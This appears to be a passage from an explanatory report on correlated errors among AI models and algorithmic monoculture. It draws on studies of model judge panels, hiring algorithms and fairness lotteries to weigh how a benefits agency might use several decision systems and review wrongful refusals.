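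The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such pair. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. In two further tests with similar tasks, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

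Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, and Kohli deliberately included some on which people disagreed, so a model that sides with a large minority isn't clearly wrong. But on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.7. People's errors are also correlated, though less strongly. Ten human answers to the same questions were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones.

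Models can also agree with one another more than they agree with people. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) describes three models that diagnosed students' difficulties in 100 mathematics tutoring conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of models scored 0.76 to 0.78. Each model scored 0.52 to 0.60 against the answers that human raters had settled on. The raters had often disagreed before settling on those answers, so diagnosis is partly a matter of judgement. Still, anyone who saw only the models' answers would have thought the diagnoses more reliable than they were.

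Kohli's title mentions votes, but the formula for effective number applies to averages and not directly to majority votes. In both of the invented tasks that illustrated Eckhardt and Lee's model, three versions have an effective number of 1.9, but a majority vote among them fails 20% more often in one task than in the other.

Chen proves that pairwise correlations do not determine how often three or more models all fail together. Chen tested 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all would fail on 2.3%. Seventeen problems is a small count, but every model also failed together more often than such a calculation predicted on programming problems and on a harder set of mathematics problems.

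The form of the question also affects how often models fail together. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions, once with answer options and once without. Every model failed ten of the questions without options, but at least one model answered each question correctly when options were given. Some of this difference is luck, since someone in a large group of guessers will pick the right option. A yes-or-no decision on a benefit claim leaves even more room for luck, so a panel of models may look more diverse than it would if each model had to calculate the worker's income.

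Legal questions have given similar results. On the Colombian test, a majority vote among the 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the majority often chose a different answer. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues give no chance level for this figure, so it is hard to compare with the 60% on Helm.

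### Are stronger models more alike?

Kim and Goel found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, whereas Nogueira and colleagues found that programs written by stronger models overlapped less with other models' programs in which tests they failed. These findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of similarity.

The leaderboard studies compare answers across thousands of questions. The code study takes one programming problem at a time and compares which tests two programs fail, regardless of whether their wrong outputs match. Suppose two strong models fail the same five problems out of 100, but one model's programs are too slow for large inputs and the other's mishandle empty inputs. The models then fail exactly the same problems but have no failed tests in common.

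The scores are on different scales too. Nogueira and colleagues' score equals the correlation multiplied by √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests, so with ten tests it can't exceed 3. Their average score of 2.04 corresponds to a correlation of 0.68. The correlation is 0.27 for the least similar pair of models and 0.80 for a pair of weak models. None of these figures is comparable with Kohli's 0.39, which describes errors across cases.

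The kind of task may also matter. A weak model can guess on a multiple-choice question, and those guesses are spread across the options. Guessing seldom gets a program through its tests, and Nogueira and colleagues suggest that weaker models fall back on generic solutions, which tend to fail in the same places. They also discarded programs that failed basic tests, while the leaderboard data included every wrong answer. The leaderboard studies covered hundreds of models and the code study only twelve, so a few unusual models could have influenced its result.

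A benefits office that asks its models for a decision on each claim is in a situation closer to that of the leaderboard studies, so it should not assume that better models will make its panel more diverse. Better models can still be a good choice. If the error correlation ρ rises from 0.3 to 0.5 but each model's error rate falls from 20% to 5%, the share of cases that two models both get wrong falls from 8.8% to 2.6%.

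### Where the shared errors come from

Having the same developer explains little of the correlation between models. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies, and each of the three most correlated pairs contained models from two different companies. The main causes of the correlation must therefore be common across the industry.

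Shared training data is an obvious possible cause, since developers draw on much of the same public text. But none of these studies varied the data while keeping everything else the same. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger in models given extra training to follow instructions. Switching to Mamba, a different kind of network, did not seem enough to make models more diverse. Both results suggest that training is a more likely cause than the design of the network, but they don't show which part of training is responsible.

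Models may also resemble one another because developers train them on other models' output. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) mention this as one possible reason for the narrow range of behaviour they found in 38 models from 20 providers, but they call it an intuition and did not test it. Outsiders would struggle to test it, because a company need not disclose whose output it has used.

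Eckhardt and Lee showed that hard questions can cause correlated errors even among versions that share only the task. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. Kohli grouped the sentence pairs by how much people disagreed about them. The grouping accounted for 7% of the panel's shortfall compared with independent judges when there were three groups, and 14% when there were ten.

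However, Kohli's test shows only that the models' shared errors are not mainly on questions that people disagree about. If most models have learned the same false statement from the web, a question about it is hard for models even if people find it easy, so difficulty and shared training can both explain the same error.

Some shared errors come from the system around the models. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, had four models search 15,600 annual reports of American companies for numerical limits in loan agreements, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. To save effort, the system showed all four models the same selected passages, typically about 12% of a document. Gun then had other models read in full 220 of the reports in which all four had found no limit. Sixteen of these contained one, which suggests that the four models missed a limit in about 5%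 of all such reports. All 16 misses came from rules the four models shared, such as the rule for selecting passages or the instructions on which clauses to look for.

Comparing the models could not have revealed this. When Gun changed one shared rule to also count limits in documents attached to the reports, each model's share of reports with a limit rose by about three percentage points, but disagreement between any two models changed by no more than 0.3 points. Gun's figures depend on the models that read the full reports, and those models may have missed some limits. A benefits office that gives every model the same summary of a claimant's file would be in the same position as the three imagined Robodebt teams, who all had the same annual income figures.

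### Choosing models by their joint errors

Choosing models from different developers achieves little by itself. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims, using classifiers that read each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This share can rise even when errors are less correlated, because the second model may make more errors of its own.

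The share of false claims that both models accepted varied much more between individual pairs than between these averages, from 0.5% to 29%. It therefore makes sense to choose a panel by how often its members are wrong together rather than by who made them. To measure this directly, an agency needs many cases with known answers. If one pair is jointly wrong on 1% of cases and another on 2%, a test of 500 cases will on average show five joint errors for the first and ten for the second, a difference that chance can easily hide. An agency that compares hundreds of pairs will also tend to pick one that was lucky, so it should check its choice on new cases.

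Tieman and Markou found a way to choose a panel without known answers. They collected the 38 models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better a compression program could shorten two models' replies together than separately. Replies that compress well together have more structure in common. On ten benchmarks, the panels of five with the most diverse replies gave a wrong majority answer to 11.4 questions in 100, compared with 12.7 for panels whose members were just as accurate. The diverse panels gave a correct majority answer to 72.4 questions in 100 and the other panels to 71.6, with no majority on the rest. The improvement is small, but the method takes little work.

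Diversity helps most when the models in a group are about equally good. Chen compared three different models of similar accuracy with three answers from the best single model, and the mixed group was 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average. But on a hard benchmark, across all groups of three from a set of 15 models, the majority was on average ten points less accurate than the group's best member. The two weaker models often outvoted the strong one. Giving more weight to better judges barely improved Kohli's panel, and weights based on the correlations helped in one test and hurt in another.

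An agency that knows which model is best for its own cases could instead use that model alone. It should not treat the model's consistency as a substitute for a second opinion. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) had models answer each question 50 times and found that agreement among a model's own answers was only a weak sign of correctness. Agreement was least useful for the most consistent of the leading models.

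Asking each question in two opposite forms can expose some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues paired every claim with one that must be true if the first is false. For example, an agency might ask whether a worker's monthly income is above $1,700 and, separately, whether it is $1,700 or less. If two models each answer yes to both questions, they must share an error. In the models' written answers, this check revealed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted. It cannot reveal the rest, because a model that answers both questions incorrectly does not contradict itself.

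People therefore need to check some of the cases on which the models agree, using the full file, because caseworkers who were sent only the disagreements would never see a unanimous error. If 5% of an agency's unanimous refusals were wrong, a random sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the wrong refusals.

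## Diversity as a defence against monoculture

An agency can estimate how often its systems are wrong together by checking a sample of unanimous refusals, but this helps only the people in the sample. Others with the same kind of claim will keep getting the same wrong answer as long as the same systems decide. This is the danger of *monoculture*, in which many decisions or decision-makers rely on the same or very similar systems.

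Diversity can counter monoculture in two ways. An agency can have several systems vote on every claim, in the hope of making fewer mistakes, or it can have different systems decide different claims. The second approach can stop mistakes from always falling on the same people, though it doesn't make mistakes rarer.

### A second, different system

Suppose that 2% of the people who qualify for a benefit have hard claims, on which θ is 0.5, and that every system decides the other claims correctly. One system then wrongly refuses 1% of the people who qualify. A majority vote of three systems is also wrong on half of the hard claims, so it refuses 1% as well and the agency gains nothing from the two extra systems.

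A claimant who can apply again may gain a lot from separately built systems. Anyone whom the first system wrongly refused must have a hard claim, so the second system accepts that person with probability 0.5, whereas an identical system would refuse again. If the systems failed independently, the first refusal would not indicate that the claim was hard, and the second system would accept it with probability 0.99.

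| Second system | Accepts a wrongly refused claimant | Qualified people refused by both |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the first | never | 1% |
| Separately built | 50% of the time | 0.5% |
| Failing independently | 99% of the time | 0.01% |

When θ is above one half, voting and spreading have opposite effects. If θ were 0.6 on the hard claims, a system picked at random would accept 40% of them, while a vote among many systems would refuse nearly all of them, no matter how often people applied.

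Dividing claims among separately built systems also makes a disaster less likely. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 qualified claimants have hard claims, all of which depend on one rule that half of all programmers misread. An agency with a single system is equally likely to wrongly refuse all 2,000 or none. If it divides the claims among twenty separately built systems, it will usually wrongly refuse between 500 and 1,500. People with identical claims will also get different answers, which someone may notice.

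But a second application also gives people who don't qualify another chance. If 2% of their claims are just as hard, one system wrongly accepts 1% of all their claims, and a second application raises that to 1.5%.

### People whom every system fails

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, introduced the term *outcome homogenization* for what happens when the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker. They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. For two systems with failure rates p₁ and p₂, the ratio is

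H = P(both fail) / (p₁p₂).

The ratio would be 1 if the systems failed together only by chance. In the example, it is 0.005 / 0.01² = 50 for two separately built systems and 100 for two identical ones.

Researchers suspected that systems with shared components would fail the same people more often. To test this, they trained models on credit and census data, with either all the models learning from the same records or each learning from separate records drawn from the same source. The error rates were almost identical, so an accuracy test would not have revealed that the models with shared records generally had more failures in common.

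Sharing a large pre-trained model had mixed effects on shared failures. With photographs of faces, models adapted from the same pre-trained model failed on the same people less often than models trained from scratch. Shared components therefore do not reliably predict shared failures.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial systems that recognise speech or identify the tone of a text or the emotion in a face, using results from three companies' systems on each of eleven datasets. On one set of spoken digits, the three systems had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their failures had been independent, all three would have failed together on 2.7% of the recordings, but they did so on 12.9%.

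Improving a system did little for the people whom every system failed. These shared failures made up 27% of the mistakes that an improving system could have corrected, but only 10% of those it did correct. Amazon's system, for example, began to correctly classify 78 texts that all three systems had misclassified, but began to misclassify 78 others that the other two already got wrong.

Toups and colleagues could roughly reproduce these patterns with a two-level version of Eckhardt and Lee's model, but only by assuming that about a quarter of the cases were some 3.5 times as hard as average for the systems. The researchers had no trouble labelling the faces that all three systems failed on.

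*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines real job applications rather than benchmark tests. It uses the records of pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for 156 employers. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position recommended or rejected them based on how they played. The data cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people between 2018 and 2022.

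Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected by all ten. The average rejection rate was 41.8%, so if the ten decisions had been independent, about 0.02% would have been rejected everywhere. That comparison is rough, since people who apply for ten positions may be weaker candidates or choose more selective jobs. But the researchers also ran every applicant through every model, and each applicant got a recommendation from at least one. They calculated that people would need 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

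Some of the repetition was automatic, because 42 of the models served more than one company. Different models also shared information, because twelve of the games were the same for every position and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days. If someone played badly on a distracting day, the next employer they applied to in that period would have received the same results.

The researchers contrast this with an earlier study that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms, where the rejections were consistent with independent decisions. The contrast may be weaker than it looks, because the applicants in that study were invented. If they were about equally qualified, θ would have varied little between them, and rejections would look independent even if the same firms would agree about real applicants.

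A job market simulated by Kim and colleagues suggests that language models could bring similar problems to hiring. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) compared ten families of models before and after post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give useful answers. Post-training made the models agree more about applicants' quality. It also increased the share of applicants rejected by every model and widened the differences between demographic groups.

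### Is monoculture harmful?

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman make a well-known moral case against this kind of exclusion. They concede that an employer who selects staff by a pointless criterion mostly hurts its own business, and that applicants have no general right to a sensible employer. But if most employers use the same tool, one pointless criterion can shut a person out of an entire line of work. Exclusion on that scale needs a justification, which a pointless criterion can't provide, and even a criterion that serves the employers well may not be enough. They would therefore break up the uniformity, for example by picking at random among equally accurate models, instead of trying to perfect a single tool.

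Their concession does not apply to a benefits office. Someone who meets the conditions in the statute has a right to the benefit, so even one mistaken refusal wrongs that person, though scale makes the wrong worse.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reject the argument from exclusion against monoculture. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will be left without work whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety, although monoculture changes which ten. Even when firms share an algorithm, rejection by one doesn't imply rejection by all, because the best candidates take jobs and the next firm has to go further down the same list.

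That reply depends on a fixed number of places. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that separate algorithms would get more people hired if firms hired everyone who scored above a set threshold, but they object that this assumes extra jobs. An entitlement does work this way, because the agency must pay everyone who qualifies. Their reply therefore applies to jobs and to places at colleges or on training courses, but not to the means test.

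Monoculture can also lower the quality of decisions. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) consider two firms that each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can rely on its own recruiters or on a slightly more accurate algorithm available to both.

An invented example uses one of the ranking models they discuss. Three candidates are worth 200, 100 and 0 to either firm. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for the recruiters and 0.46 for the algorithm. The recruiters put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

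| The firm uses | Rival uses its own recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own recruiters | 124.1 | 122.9 |
| The algorithm | 127.7 | 123.6 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. But when both adopt it, each gets 123.6, less than the 124.1 it had before. Part of the gain from switching comes from taking good candidates away from the rival. If both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires second must also use the same flawed list instead of assessing the remaining candidates afresh.

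Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen however accurate the recruiters are, provided two conditions hold. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top choice must on average be better than its second choice. And a firm that hires second must do better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, some better algorithm will do harm, though a nearly perfect one would benefit both firms.

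The loss in this example is under half a per cent. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, found that the loss can be much larger when there are many firms. In their model, firms that evaluate candidates separately hire almost only the best ones, because a candidate gets a job if their highest score from any firm is good enough, and the highest of many scores separates strong candidates from weak ones. This result requires very large scoring errors to be rare and the firms' errors to be independent. The evidence on hiring algorithms gives little reason to expect independence.

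Peng and Garg also found advantages in monoculture. Under monoculture, everyone who gets a job gets it at their favourite firm, because all firms want the same candidates. Monoculture also reduces the disadvantage of people who can send only a few applications. This matters in American college admissions, where students who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

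*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a bound on the loss from monoculture in one kind of hiring market where firms are free to choose their own methods. It concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining many algorithms into one. In their simulation of hiring from a pool of 1,000 candidates, firms that all used the average of many separate scores chose slightly better people than firms that each used their own score. Firms that shared a single, unaveraged score did worst. This favours combining algorithms over having each firm use its own when the algorithms' errors are independent. When most of the algorithms make the same mistake, the combined one makes it too and applies it to everyone.

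Hedden and Raghavan find another objection to monoculture more compelling, which is that a single system can rule out an option too early. Suppose an employment office uses one system to fill places on a training course, and the first few older people it sends happen to do badly. The system stops choosing older people and so gets no evidence about whether others would have benefited. If several offices each learned from their own results, there would be a better chance that at least one kept sending older people. Hedden and Raghavan prove that in a simple model of repeated choice between two options, separate groups of decision-makers are more likely to find out in the long run which option is better. But they add that a single system can avoid this problem if its designers make it experiment occasionally.

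### Equal treatment and lotteries

If an agency spreads claims among different systems, two workers with the same payslips may get different decisions. The systems would differ in their priorities as well as their mistakes. *Street-Level AI* (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of cases and found that some prioritised vulnerability and others the better predicted outcome, so a person's chance of help would depend on which model handled the claim.

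Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that fairness sometimes requires randomness. They draw on the philosopher John Broome's theory that a person has a *claim* to a good when fairness gives some reason for them to receive it. When there is too little for everyone, a lottery weighted by the strength of each claim gives every claimant a chance, with better odds for those with stronger claims. If one patient would survive a kidney transplant with probability 0.51 and another with probability 0.49, always choosing the first ignores the second patient's claim because of a tiny difference.

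The example is less convincing when the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, and Jain and colleagues accept that a lottery could then be very unfair. They propose giving some places to the people with the strongest claims and drawing lots only for the rest. Their other reason for randomising is uncertainty. If equally good models disagree about a person, an agency that follows one of them acts as though it knew more than it does.

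Researchers tested a partial lottery on Swiss unemployment records, aiming to help the quarter of people most at risk of staying out of work for a year. They trained eleven models on different samples of the data. Anyone whom all eleven models put in the top quarter got a place, and the others' chances depended on how many models had chosen them. With one type of model, the lottery allocated 32% of the places, and the share of all places that went to people who did stay unemployed fell only from 64.3% to 64.1%.

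Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness favours lotteries, even for scarce goods. If two candidates ought to have chances of 90% and 10%, always picking the first comes closer to those chances than giving each 50%. This is a good argument against careless randomising, but a weaker one against the weighted lottery that Jain and colleagues suggest.

Neither side's argument supports a lottery over entitlements. Jain and colleagues say it would be unfair to randomise verdicts in criminal trials, because each defendant's case has to be judged on its own. The same is true of the means test. The rule entitles a worker with a monthly income of $1,690 to the benefit, and nobody else has to go without as a result.

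Hedden and Raghavan point out that a single system also makes discrimination easier to find, because every result comes from the same ranking. The pymetrics records illustrate how discrimination can be harder to find with many models. The company's researchers pooled all applications and found no racial differences large enough to prompt scrutiny under American guidelines. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found such differences against Black applicants in about 11% of the positions they could test.

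A single error can also be easier to undo. Once the Australian government accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could cancel every Robodebt debt based on it. If twenty programs had each made a different mistake, officials would have had to find and reverse twenty kinds of wrong debt. But somebody has to recognise the error first, and under Robodebt this took years.

An agency can get much of the benefit of a second system and still treat like cases alike if it sends every claim to the same first system and every claim that system refuses to the same second one. Two workers with identical payslips would then go through identical steps.

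### Caseworkers and judges

Human decision-makers vary more than copies of a program do. Jain and colleagues cite research showing that judges often disagree about the same case and decide similar cases differently over time. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues cited a study of American employers in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. An applicant whom a biased firm rejected had a reasonable chance of fairer treatment at another.

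But people also make the same mistakes. Hedden and Raghavan cite evidence that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent. Toups and colleagues compared two dermatologists with two computer models on 656 photographs of skin lesions, which biopsies had shown to be malignant or benign. Both pairs were wrong together more often than expected by chance, and the effect was stronger for the doctors. Two doctors are too few to show that people are generally more alike than machines, but the result undermines the assumption that a second human opinion is independent.

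Caseworkers in one agency have even more in common, since they share manuals, training and managers. Suppose a manual contains a worked example that wrongly skips unpaid weeks, and 90% of caseworkers follow it. If one caseworker wrongly refuses someone because of the example, there is only a 10% chance that another would decide correctly. A hundred caseworkers would be nearly as uniform as a single program. The ten who didn't follow the example could still be valuable if the agency listened when they pointed out that the manual contradicts the rule.

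If the manual is correct but 30% of caseworkers independently misread the rule, a wrongly refused claimant has a 70% chance of getting the right decision from another caseworker. If the agency had instead hired a caseworker chosen at random to write its program, there would be a 30% chance that the program refused every such claimant every time. The average number of mistakes is the same, but with the program, claimants can't get a better answer from someone else.

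Still, human inconsistency isn't a good safeguard. Jain and colleagues point out that it doesn't distribute chances according to the strength of people's claims, and that social biases tend to concentrate bad outcomes on people already disadvantaged. A claimant also has to know that another caseworker might decide differently, and have the time and confidence to ask.

### What a diversity rule should measure

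A legislature might try to prevent monoculture by requiring agencies or employers to use systems from several vendors. Compliance would be easy to check, but the systems could still fail on the same people. Models from different AI companies can share most of their mistakes. The pymetrics models all came from one vendor, yet they differed enough that each applicant passed at least one.

The number of systems is also a poor measure of diversity. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes a market in which ten agents running on the same model made forecasts. Together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and the market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent alone.

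A better rule would require agencies to measure joint failures against a specified baseline, because the choice of baseline can decide the result. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo (2026) shows that signs of excessive agreement can virtually disappear when the analyst changes the definition of independence or the set of models and questions. If the analyst treats all claims as equally hard, the two separately built systems in the earlier example fail together 50 times as often as expected under independence. If the analyst accounts for the 2% of claims that are hard, the expected rate of joint failure is 0.5%, exactly the observed rate.

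Toups and colleagues chose the simpler baseline partly because a case that is hard for one group of people or systems may be easy for another. They also point out that being failed by every system can seriously harm a person, whether or not the case was hard. A legal rule would therefore work better if it counted the people whom every system fails. Two systems that each wrongly refuse 10% of qualified claimants, with 2% refused by both, have a homogenization ratio of only 2. The pair in the example has a ratio of 50 but refuses a quarter as many people twice, so a limit on the ratio would favour the worse pair.

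An agency could estimate the danger by running the second system on refusals that it knows to be wrong. With 200 such cases, its estimate of the share that the second system also refuses would be accurate to within about seven percentage points. The cases should come partly from random checks of full files, because appeals reveal only the mistakes that people contest. The agency should also report the results separately for different groups. On the darkest skin, the two dermatology models were both wrong 8.2 percentage points more often than they would be if their errors were independent, while on the lightest skin this happened slightly less often than independent errors would produce.

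Employers can't do this by themselves, since no firm sees how other firms treated the same applicant. Toups and colleagues therefore suggest that public policy provide for monitoring across decision-makers and redress for people whom all the systems fail. A regulator would need access to records like those from pymetrics, which let researchers follow one person from employer to employer.

When only one agency can grant a benefit, redress for a wrongful refusal has to come from within the agency or from a tribunal. Most mistakes would remain if claimants had to ask for redress. Suppose the agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people, and the separately built system would disagree with about half of those refusals. If one in five of these people requested a review by the second system, it would help about 100 of them. If every refusal went to that system automatically, it would disagree with about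 500 of the wrong ones. A caseworker could then examine the disagreements, so that people who don't qualify wouldn't get the benefit merely because one of the two systems had accepted them.

The second system should not see the first one's answer. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied groups of AI agents working together under a coordinating agent. In a hiring task, one biased agent created differences between demographic groups that remained after the researchers removed that agent. Using a mixture of models did not solve the problem.

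The review also needs information that the first decision did not use. If an employer has reported the same wages twice, every system that reads the payroll record will calculate too high an income, even if the systems were developed independently. A reviewer who asks the worker for payslips or bank statements can find the mistake. Similarly, a tribunal adds little protection if it receives only the agency's summary of the file.
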